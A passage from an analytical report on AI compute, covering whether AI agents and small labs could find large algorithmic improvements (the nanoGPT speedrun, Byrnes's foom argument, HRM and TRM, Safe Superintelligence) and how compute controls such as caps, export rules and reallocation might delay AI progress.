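It's also unclear whether ideas found under scarcity would be useful with more compute. Researchers now mostly want methods that will still work in a larger model. Under a compute limit they could drop that requirement, so the first new improvements they found might well not scale. An optimist would reply that a fundamentally better method would probably work at any size. The speedrun, where compute is fixed, has produced both kinds of improvement. Muon spread to very large models, while other records depend on tricks that probably won't.

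DeepSeek, the example people usually cite, seems to have taken a known method further rather than found something everyone else had missed. Much of V3's saving came from mixture of experts, an old idea that richer companies were also using. Scarce compute probably changes which improvements people work on, but there is little evidence that it would uncover large ones, and even people who expect this concede that researchers would need time to change direction.

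### Adding AI systems to the search

AI systems can now do some of the searching themselves, which increases effort. How much they add to variety is less clear.

Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* reports Anthropic's figures that its Claude models write over 80% of the company's code and can speed up training code by about 52×. Anthropic also says its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before. A METR post argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Staff surveys give figures of two to four times, but METR's July study advises caution with those. Doubling research output also may not double the number of good ideas.

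The speedrun gives a more direct test. By March 2026, AI systems had contributed to four records, all with modest changes. *Aster* (2026) cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by using memory more efficiently and avoiding repeated calculations. Another system, Station, found that the compiled code was not applying one of the settings, a bug that human contributors had missed for months. This is a small example of an AI system adding variety, since people had stopped looking for such a fault.

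For its July study, METR had six AI models work on the March record, each with up to $10,000 for model use and GPU time over five days. Two older models found nothing that survived retesting. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%. Up to a budget of about $3,300, Opus 4.8 achieved at least as much as human labour would have for the same money. Above that, human labour would have achieved more. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted most of the two models' changes but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs".

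*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes about 10,000 training runs by two AI agents on a different track, where the aim is to reach the target in as few steps as possible by changing mainly the optimiser. The agents beat the human record of 2,990 steps by 60 steps, mostly by combining methods that others had published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent found any improvement.

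Newer models did much better in August. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models without internet access, starting from a recipe that took 3,290 steps. Anthropic's Fable 5 cut this to 2,726, over four-fifths of the way to the latest human claim of 2,600. But across 153 runs, nearly all the models found the same winning ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. The best models stood out by running careful experiments and retesting ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe.

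In the search illustration, those 153 runs would count as far fewer than 153 independent searches. If they all fail to find a method, we should become more confident that no combination of familiar ideas would have worked, but not much more confident that no unfamiliar method remains to be found. Prime Intellect can't tell whether the lack of new ideas is a limit of the models or a result of the competition, which rewards small, steady gains.

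Compute might also limit what AI researchers can add, however many of them there are. People who expect this point out that researchers have to run experiments, and that as ideas get harder to find, each new one takes more of them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a precise version of the argument, which uses a standard formula from economics for the research input R:

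R = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, human or AI, and ρ measures how well one can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, more labour can't fully make up for a lack of compute, so progress has a maximum speed. Epoch AI suggested a ρ of −0.4, based on American manufacturing, while Forethought thinks the value for AI research is between −0.2 and 0. The table shows how much faster progress would be if labour increased and compute stayed the same.

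| Research labour multiplied by | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 10 | 2.4× | 2.8× |
| 1,000 | 4.9× | 10× |
| No limit | 5.7× | 32× |

The choice of ρ makes little difference if research labour doubles or even increases tenfold, which is nearer to what laboratories report now. It becomes important only if AI systems add hundreds or thousands of times as much labour.

Forethought gives several reasons to doubt the manufacturing figure. Economists estimated it from small changes in the ratio of workers to machines, and it covers extra workers but not smarter ones. More efficient methods also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If progress depended on experiments near the size of the largest training runs, progress should have slowed over the past decade. Training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, so fewer such experiments were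 possible. Forethought still puts only a 10–40% chance on AI research producing a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year without more hardware.

The speedrun evidence is mixed on whether ideas or compute limit progress. One of the two contributors METR interviewed said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. For METR's AI agents, experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost in most runs, although METR thinks its setup encouraged waste. Testing an idea on a model this small costs very little, so compute limits the search much less than it would at the frontier. AI systems are therefore likely to use up cheap, small-scale improvements first, especially published ideas that nobody has applied yet.

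## Judging whether a small lab's progress would be noticed

If a small laboratory found a large improvement that everyone else had missed, outsiders might fail to notice it for either of two reasons. The laboratory might have published nothing, sold nothing and bought too little hardware to attract attention. Or it might have published a paper whose approach is so unfamiliar that nobody can tell whether it matters. Inspections and reporting duties can help outsiders find unpublished work, but they do little for a published paper that needs someone competent to test it.

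The measure for this use of "compute overhang" is the time between an advance and outsiders understanding it, which has two parts:

time unnoticed = time until outsiders see the work + time until they interpret it correctly

Much of the delay in noticing the progress behind OpenAI's o1 probably came before the announcement, since rivals reproduced the technique within months of it. When a lab publishes a paper, nearly all the delay comes from the time readers take to interpret it.

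### Which signals a small lab gives off

| Signal | Large developer | Team with about ten H100s | What outsiders still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Large orders that suppliers and investors talk about | Looks like any other small customer | What the chips are computing |
| Power | Hundreds of megawatts | About 7 kilowatts | Whether the chips are training models or serving users |
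| Hiring | Many job adverts and well-known recruits | A handful of people | Whether their idea works |
| Papers and code | Often withheld | Usually the best signal, if the team publishes | Whether the method works at larger scale |
| Products | Millions of people can try them | Usually none | What the developer hasn't released |
| Benchmark scores | Frequent, with independent checks | Only if the team reports them | Ability outside the test |

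Outsiders can learn a lot about a large developer from its hardware. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* estimates the size of leading models from the memory of the chips that run them. A very large model runs efficiently only if it fits in the memory of one group of tightly linked chips. Nvidia's older systems had 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes per group, while Google's had 8 terabytes and Amazon's had 6. Nesov concluded that Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, the largest flagship models at the time, probably had several trillion parameters, and that serving their users took many hundreds of megawatts. This is an informed guess, and the method works only for a company that serves many users.

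Outsiders can learn almost nothing about a team with ten H100s from its power or compute use. Its chips draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car, and the amount of compute doesn't distinguish it from harmless businesses. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found that ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or training recommendation systems takes more compute than the misuses of small models it studied.

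Rules triggered by large training runs will also miss such a team. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses 10²⁵ FLOP as its threshold for models that might pose systemic risks. Small models are improving quickly. In Puri's data on more than 5,000 open models, the model size needed for an average score of 35% on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. Puri cautions that developers may have tuned some models to do well on the benchmarks, so the size of a useful model may have fallen by less.

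That leaves papers, code and the reputations of the people involved. If a small team publishes, the main danger is that readers will misjudge its findings.

### Byrnes's argument for little warning

The most developed case for expecting outsiders to miss something important comes from Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes works on the safety of AI that would learn in roughly the way a brain does. He expects a small group with a new kind of algorithm to build superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He guesses that the new approach is 5 to 25 years away. The argument has four premises:

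1. Language models won't reach superintelligence, but another algorithm will. One human brain design learned to farm, do science and build rockets, and the instructions for growing it fit in a fairly small genome. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet.
2. The new algorithm will need very little compute. Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU could train a human-level system, though he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s.
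3. Once the approach does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence will take at most about 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time, and possibly almost none of either.
4. Until then, hardly anyone will care. Researchers will be publishing papers and code about toy models that do much less than existing chatbots, and with costs this low they won't need a product to pay for more chips.

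The second premise is easy to quantify. Byrnes expects the training to take a thousandth of the compute that training a language model took in 2022. GPT-4, trained that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his estimate comes to about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or one five-hundredth of the EU's threshold. Ten H100s running at 40% of full speed would take about two months, though Byrnes expects a couple of weeks. Renting them for two months would cost $20,000 to $40,000.

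The third premise relies on a difference between learning by imitating people and learning by working things out. Language models become useful early because they imitate human text. A system that learns mostly for itself may be useless for most of its development, and whatever gets it to human level may soon take it further. Byrnes compares such a system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human was hard, but making it much better than any human took little extra work.

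In this scenario, outsiders misread the work for years. They might then miss the last stage, because the team is still testing its system and hasn't released anything.

One reply is that earlier advances left public traces. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the main steps towards today's language models, from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 and the Transformer in 2017 to reasoning models in 2024. Anybody could read about most of these long before they led to a powerful system, but readers didn't necessarily recognise their importance. Byrnes points out that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. Few readers of the Transformer paper probably foresaw GPT-4, but outsiders had almost six years between the two to change their minds. They would lose most of that time if Byrnes's third premise held.

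Another reply is that capable systems have so far needed scale, and that an inefficient version of a new algorithm will probably come before an efficient one. A commenter on the essay expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research. The first version might be 1,000 times less efficient than a human brain. If methods then improved by 6× a year, the rate in one estimate for language models, removing that inefficiency would take nearly four years. Doing so in Byrnes's two years would require improvement of about 32× a year.

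Byrnes doesn't think the rates of improvement for language models apply to a brain-like system. He argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that language models have had a long run of improvements because they depend on huge amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't. He also asks what would slow researchers down once the new approach was clearly working. The commenter answers that the efficiency work itself would, since much of what makes language models work would fit in a 30-page guide but took years of research to find.

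The comparison with AlphaZero may give little support to Byrnes's argument. The same commenter estimates that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute, which is a lot for a team with ten chips. Good Go programs also existed before AlphaZero. If today's language models correspond to those programs, as Byrnes tentatively suggests, AI might already be doing much of the world's work when the new algorithm arrives, in which case people would be watching AI research very closely.

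Readers also disagreed about whether a half-finished AI would look impressive. One supposed that the brain relies on 20 innovations and argued that, because evolution works in small steps, each was presumably useful when it appeared. An AI with only some of them should therefore already be noticeably capable. Another replied that researchers copying the brain needn't add the innovations in the order they evolved. A copy of a modern steam engine, built piece by piece, might likewise do nothing until the last piece is in place.

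The weakest point is how little support Byrnes gives for his numbers. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* complained that only intuition supported the claim that a small group that few people are tracking will suddenly reach the frontier. The complaint seems fair, since Byrnes says he won't defend the compute estimate in the essay.

One sceptic estimated about a 3% chance that a team with less than the equivalent of 32 H100s would take its AI from unimpressive to superintelligent within two weeks, before any larger group built powerful AI. But Byrnes allows up to two years, so his claim could be much more likely. The same sceptic thought the huge investment in AI favoured a gradual view by about two to one, because people who expected a sudden breakthrough hadn't predicted that investment. By that ratio, someone who gave Byrnes's view even odds would lower it to one in three.

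The absence of impressive results from small teams is hardly evidence against Byrnes, because he predicts none until shortly before the end. An unfamiliar system that does something language models can't would be better evidence, and in 2025 some people thought they had found one.

### The tiny recursive models of 2025

In June 2025, the Singapore laboratory Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million parameters and a design it said was inspired by the brain. Sapient claimed a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. In each puzzle, the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Posts on X about HRM got over 4 million views.

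That October, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) did better in *Less is More* with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler network a quarter of the size. TRM drafts an answer, repeatedly updates hidden working notes, and uses them to revise the answer. It goes through this process up to 16 times.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
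| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary small network | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

TRM's ARC-AGI runs took about three days on four H100s. They used at most about 10²¹ FLOP, and renting the GPUs would cost roughly $430 to $860. Someone looking only at the model sizes and scores could easily have concluded that a very small project had found a better way to reason than Google had.

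ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* shows why that would have been a mistake. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles and got 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The 32% is still impressive for such a small model, but when the testers replaced HRM's brain-inspired design with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, the score came within about five points of the original.

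The outer loop, in which the model feeds its answer back in and revises it, mattered more. Allowing one revision during training added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The testers then trained HRM on only the 400 puzzles it would face in the evaluation, using their worked examples but not their answers. It still scored 31%, so most of its performance came from studying those particular puzzles.

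HRM also can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on. It learns a label for each puzzle during training and uses that label to recall the rule, without seeing the puzzle's worked examples alongside the question. TRM uses similar labels. A language model has to work out the rule from the examples in the question, so the table doesn't compare the systems on the same task.

TRM has other limits that one wouldn't expect in a general method. Adding layers lowered its accuracy on Sudoku, probably because there was too little data for a bigger network. The version that did best on Sudoku, at 87.4%, scored zero on mazes.

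ARC Prize published its analysis in August 2025, about two months after HRM came out. Most unfamiliar work would probably take longer to understand, because HRM's code was public, its claim was famous and the benchmark's own organisers tested it. Many people also overestimated HRM's importance at first, which is the opposite of the mistake Byrnes worries about.

Dismissing the whole approach would also have been wrong. In August, ARC Prize found that HRM's inner recursion, the repeated updating of its hidden state, added little. In October, Jolicoeur-Martineau reported changing the training so that the network learned from the full sequence of updates instead of only the last steps, and TRM's Sudoku accuracy rose from 56.5% to 87.4%.

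TRM has since attracted a lot of follow-up research. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that it won first place in the competition's paper awards, although ARC Prize credits the competition's top score to a different kind of training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) studied the roles of the puzzle labels and of extra computation at test time. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) tried a different type of network inside the loop, and *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) are further variations. Judging by their titles, most of the related papers these papers cite try to improve the design or explain why it works. This looks like a healthy specialist field, but there is no sign yet of a system that can do general intellectual work.

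The Mamba-2 paper still describes HRM's result as challenging the belief that reasoning needs massive scale. This is true for these puzzles, but a reader who hadn't seen ARC Prize's analysis might think it applies to reasoning in general.

### A rich laboratory that publishes little

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is well known in the field because Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it, but outsiders know very little about its research.

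JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes Safe Superintelligence (SSI) as a company of about 20 people whose website contained little beyond a 223-word mission statement. SSI said it would release nothing until it had built superintelligence. Sutskever told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from OpenAI's.

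By late August 2026, SSI had raised $7 billion and had more than 50 staff, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). An investor claimed that a first model was days away. A month earlier, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia had taken a substantial stake in SSI, which said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. The deal also gives SSI access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

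SSI's money gives a rough upper limit on its compute. If SSI spent half of its $7 billion on H100s at $1.50 to $3 an hour and ran them at 40% of full speed, it would get about 2 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If it put a tenth of that into one final training run, roughly the share OpenAI did in 2024, the run would be a few times larger than the speculative estimate for GPT-5. So SSI could probably afford to train a model of frontier size, but outsiders don't know how much it has spent or on what.

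The promised tenfold increase is even less informative, because SSI hasn't said what it is starting from. Going from 20,000 chips to 200,000 would put SSI among the biggest developers, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 would not. If SSI really has a new approach, the plan is slight evidence against the idea that such an approach needs hardly any compute. A team that needed only ten H100s would have little reason to want so many more, although it might use them to run many experiments at once.

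Staff numbers are also weak evidence. SSI has roughly fifty people, far fewer than the 1,000 or more at OpenAI and Anthropic, but that many good researchers are enough to develop a new method. The count is also only an estimate, since SSI discourages employees from mentioning the company on LinkedIn.

Investors' confidence in a lab is not a reliable sign that they have seen remarkable results. SSI's valuation rose from $5 billion to $30 billion in one funding round, but JNS describes Sutskever himself as the main reason investors put money in, and they could sensibly bet on his record without having seen any results. Secrecy is no better a guide to a lab's progress, because a company has reasons to keep quiet whether its research is going well or badly.

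### A checklist for unfamiliar work

| Question | Raises concern | Lowers concern |
|---|---|---|
| Does the result survive a hidden test? | The score holds up on tasks the team has never seen | The score collapses |
| Can the system learn something new? | It picks up an unfamiliar kind of task from a few examples | It needs separate training for each task |
| Does the new idea cause the gain? | Performance collapses without it | An ordinary network does nearly as well |
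| What happens with ten times the compute? | Steady improvement | Little change, or worse results |
| Can it do useful work that language models can't? | Yes, and the range of work is growing by the month | It still only solves puzzles |
| What is the team doing? | It stops publishing while it hires quickly and buys many more chips | It publishes its code and others reproduce the results |

HRM did fairly well on the hidden test but poorly on the next two questions. As of August 2026, outsiders could answer only part of the last question for SSI. That row is the weakest evidence in the table, because companies often stop publishing for ordinary commercial reasons.

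Anyone who uses a checklist like this can raise a false alarm, which wastes effort and makes people less likely to listen next time, or miss real progress, which leaves a government unprepared. Reducing one error usually increases the other, because important breakthroughs are rare and odd results are common.

Suppose 1,000 unusual results appear in a year and one of them matters. A reviewer who has a 90% chance of flagging the important one, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, will flag about 51 results, at most one of which matters. A stricter reviewer might flag only about ten but have a 50% chance of missing the important one.

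With so many false alarms, the first response should be cheap. ARC Prize's two official tests of HRM cost about $350 in computing, so testing all 51 results at that price would cost less than $20,000, plus the testers' time. Expensive or intrusive measures can be reserved for the few results that pass.

Testing helps only if there is time to act on the results. Byrnes thinks the whole transition could take two years, but that it could also take a week. If it takes two years, a government that took two months to understand what was happening would still have most of that time to respond. If it takes a week, even a prompt test would come too late, and the government would have to rely on what it had already prepared.

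## Estimating what a compute control would change

A compute control changes the course of AI if a capability arrives later than it would have without the control, or if a different actor gets it first. The usual measure is the delay, in months or years. To estimate it, we have to compare a forecast that includes the control with one that doesn't, and both can be wrong.

### Why compute is easier to control than ideas

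The standard case for compute controls comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by 19 researchers, several of them then at OpenAI. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, and anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are physical objects, and the paper gives four reasons why governments can control them more easily:

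- They are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and the data centres that house such clusters can cover several football fields.
- They are excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm.
- They are countable. An inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one is. There is no similar way to measure how good a company's researchers are.
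- Few firms make them. A single manufacturer produces most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a government has only a few places to watch.

Controls can also be narrow. AI chips for data centres made up about one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so a government could restrict them without affecting phones or games consoles.

A government that finds a data centre still doesn't know what its chips are doing. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from the time of GPT-4, Heim suggested working through cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. He guessed that fewer than 100 actors, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. A provider can cut off a customer at any time, but it knows little beyond how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Netflix rents computers from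 Amazon, a direct competitor in video, because it trusts that Amazon can't see what it does with them.

Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which policies would be desirable, so their paper is much more an argument that governments could control compute than an argument that they should.

### What each kind of control restricts

Reporting thresholds don't limit how much compute a developer can use, so they delay a capability only if officials learn something that leads them to take further action. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission and assess the model's most serious risks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order also set a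 threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but it is no longer in force.

Export controls restrict who can buy chips. In October 2022, the US banned the sale of the chips most useful for AI to Chinese organisations, and restricted exports of the equipment for making them. It updated the rules a year later and has changed them several times since.

A cap on training runs would limit the size of the largest run. Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to enforce one through the hardware. Chips could communicate quickly only within an authorised group, which would stop a developer from joining small clusters into a large one. They could also require a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, or be unable to start a large job until several parties approve it. These are sketches, and the hardware would need a lot of work before a government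 could rely on it.

Governments could instead limit the supply of new chips, either with a production quota or through what the paper calls a compute reserve. A reserve would buy most advanced chips at market price and release them gradually. If progress seemed too fast, the reserve might fill half of every order and keep the other half for at least six months.

Reallocation limits how much of its compute a company can spend on making AI more capable, without changing the total. The company can use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

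| Control | What it restricts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Nothing directly, but developers above it have extra duties | In force in the EU (10²⁵ FLOP) and California (10²⁶ FLOP) |
| Export control | Who can buy advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | American controls in force, with frequent changes |
| Cap on training runs | The size of a single run | Proposed |
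| Quota or compute reserve | The supply of new chips | Proposed |
| Reallocation | The share of compute that goes into improving capabilities | Proposed |

The closest existing example of a training cap is voluntary. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen the model's safeguards. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay. He also wants Congress to set legal limits, because voluntary measures bind only the companies that adopt them.

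Some proposals would control the models themselves. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests limiting how capable a model may be, or letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A government might prefer these limits if it trusted capability tests more than counts of chips.

### From a control to a delay

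A compute control has to work through several steps before it delays anything:

control → compute available → training runs and experiments → better methods → capability

Larger training runs also raise capability directly, even without better methods.

The effect of a control depends on where it acts on this chain. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists token taxes (charges on the text that models process), moratoriums on data centres and six-month pauses in training as commonly discussed options. A moratorium would reduce the compute available in a few years but do little this year, since existing data centres would keep running. A pause in large training runs would take effect immediately but leave most research compute available. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs took less than 10% of spending on R&D compute,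 so a company with a similar budget could keep experimenting through the pause and start its next run with better methods. A token tax would mostly fall on customers, unless it also covered the company's own use of its models for research.

To see how the other three uses of "compute overhang" would break the chain, suppose that a government caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP and worries about a capability that takes 10²⁸ FLOP today:

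- If small actors can make breakthroughs, the chain breaks at the first step. They were never going to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cap takes nothing away from them.
- If research has missed easy improvements, the chain breaks between compute and capability. Developers have less compute but also need less, and anyone who finds a thousandfold saving can build the system legally.
- If progress goes unseen, nobody repairs the chain by lowering the cap in time.

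The chain can also break when none of these is true. A company might buy smuggled chips, rent computers abroad, or link up a larger number of slower chips that the rules don't cover. It might split a training run across many small data centres, a method researchers are already working on. It might also train a permitted model and let it reason for much longer on each problem, using compute that a cap on training doesn't cover. Anyone who says a control will fail should be able to point to the step that fails, because the remedy depends on the step.

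### How long a cap lasts

The formula for how quickly a follower catches up also tells us how long a cap lasts. Let M be the compute that a capability needs today divided by the cap. With g again as the yearly improvement in methods, the capability falls below the cap after t years:

t = ln M / ln g

In the example M is 1,000, so at 3× a year the cap lasts 6.908 / 1.099, or about 6.3 years. At 6× it lasts 3.9 years, and at 60× it lasts 1.7.

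These figures assume that the cap does not affect research. If research runs at half its usual speed, a 3× improvement in methods takes two years instead of one, and the cap lasts twice as long. But research could also speed up, for example because AI systems do more of it.

| Speed of research under the cap | Lifetime at 3× a year | Lifetime at 6× a year | Lifetime at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
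| Twice the usual speed | 3.1 years | 1.9 years | 0.8 years |
| Usual speed | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Half speed | 12.6 years | 7.7 years | 3.4 years |
| Quarter speed | 25 years | 15 years | 6.7 years |

The 60× column is probably too pessimistic for a cap that everyone obeys, because followers would have no leader to copy. It would be more relevant if one country or company ignored the cap.

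Which row of the table applies depends on how much the control cuts experiments. A cap on the size of single runs might hardly affect them. About half of the pre-training innovations in Barnett's catalogue would have fitted under a cap as low as the compute used for GPT-2, although few of the recent ones would. A limit on a company's total research compute would affect experiments more. Under the formula Forethought used for combining researchers and experiments, cutting experiment compute tenfold with the same researchers slows research by a factor of 3.2 to 4.1, depending on how well labour can replace compute. That is close to the bottom row.

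Even this may understate the effect. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post that models a tenfold cut, assumes that developers can always build on training they have already done. The cut would slow them more if a new capability required them to start again from scratch, so the post suggests that a real cut would probably slow takeoff somewhat more than the model predicts.

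After the 6.3 years, a government can lower the cap to keep the capability out of reach, but at 3× a year it would have to divide the cap by three every year. After another 4.2 years the cap would fall to 10²³ FLOP, which eight H100s can do in a year. The government would then be regulating machines that a university department might own. At 6× a year, the cap would reach that level 6.4 years after it was first introduced.

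To lower a cap at the right time, a regulator needs to measure g while the cap is in force. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues suggest running a broad set of capability tests and lowering the threshold whenever a model matches an earlier score with less compute (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025). They would leave a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. They also note that the European Commission can already revise its FLOP threshold without full approval from the European Parliament. This procedure can detect an improvement only after someone has used it in a model the regulator can test, so it would miss one that a laboratory had kept to itself.

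The cap wouldn't delay some capabilities at all. AlphaFold 2, for example, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, well below a cap of 10²⁵. Sastry and colleagues therefore think compute controls suit risks from a few very large general models better than risks from small specialised ones. They add that even once a particular capability needs little compute, controls can still cover whoever has the most capable models, as long as more compute keeps producing better ones.

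### Forecasts of the delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most explicit forecast of what less compute would do. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a roughly constant rate.

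Their model has two parts. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of methods A. Methods improve when developers spend more compute on experiments, though further improvements get harder to find. In the long run this gives a simple relation:

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

Here ε measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, λ how much additional experiments speed up research, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. With their estimate of 0.454 for ε and the 0.95 they cite for λ/β, the multiplier is about 0.89. If compute grows 4× a year, the time horizon then doubles about every 7 months. If compute grows 2× a year, half the logarithmic growth rate, the time horizon doubles about every 14 months. A control that halved the logarithmic growth rate for two years would therefore delay progress by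 about one year.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which its compute grows at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems would then reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. If the systems must succeed 80% of the time, they would reach that horizon seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for harder tasks because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

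Several assumptions could change these dates:

- Compute for experiments is the only input to research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so this matters little as long as the researchers are human.
- AI systems can't greatly speed up research without more hardware. If they can, progress could continue despite a shortage of compute, and the forecast delay would be far too long.
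- The time horizon keeps responding to compute in the same way. The test of this used only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and there was some sign of diminishing returns. Allowing for those raised the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

The seven-month doubling time also comes from data up to 2025. If progress is now faster, both dates should be earlier, so the gap between them is more informative than either date.

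The slowdown in this forecast comes from a company's budget and would happen without government action. Longer lead times may also slow compute growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and releasing the product. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing by about 2.2× a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would push this back to around 2035. If that forecast is right, a cap that stopped anyone from building such a cluster before 2035 would change nothing. Comparing the cap with the old trend would wrongly attribute the five-year delay to the cap.

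*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide up their compute, let independent auditors check the figures, and then move compute away from work that makes AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company cuts capabilities research and development from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%.

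They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, a runaway period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

We can check whether a year is plausible. Going from 64% to 15% is a 4.3-fold cut. In the model Whitfill and colleagues use, the resulting delay eventually equals the time a company's compute takes to grow 4.3-fold. That is about a year if compute grows by 4× a year, and nearly two years at the 2.2× that Epoch AI gives for OpenAI. The delay builds up gradually because the company keeps the methods it has already found. The model also leaves out the runaway research that Larsen and Dean want to delay, so its agreement with the one-year figure is only mildly reassuring.

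The proposal depends on telling capabilities research from other research, but acknowledges that it can't define the difference crisply. It would count any work that makes AI more capable, even if the work also makes AI safer. Companies would have strong reasons to use computers outside the audit or to label capabilities research as something else. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic checking method isn't robust enough, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% allowance might use 21%, and the cut would be threefold instead of 4.3-fold.

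Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable. But the company would still have all its chips, and Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that compute built up during a pause could make later progress much faster.

### When only one country has less compute

Export controls should provide the best evidence because they are the only compute control that has been in force for years and restricts chips directly. Their effect is hard to estimate, though, because China might have had less compute than the US even without them.

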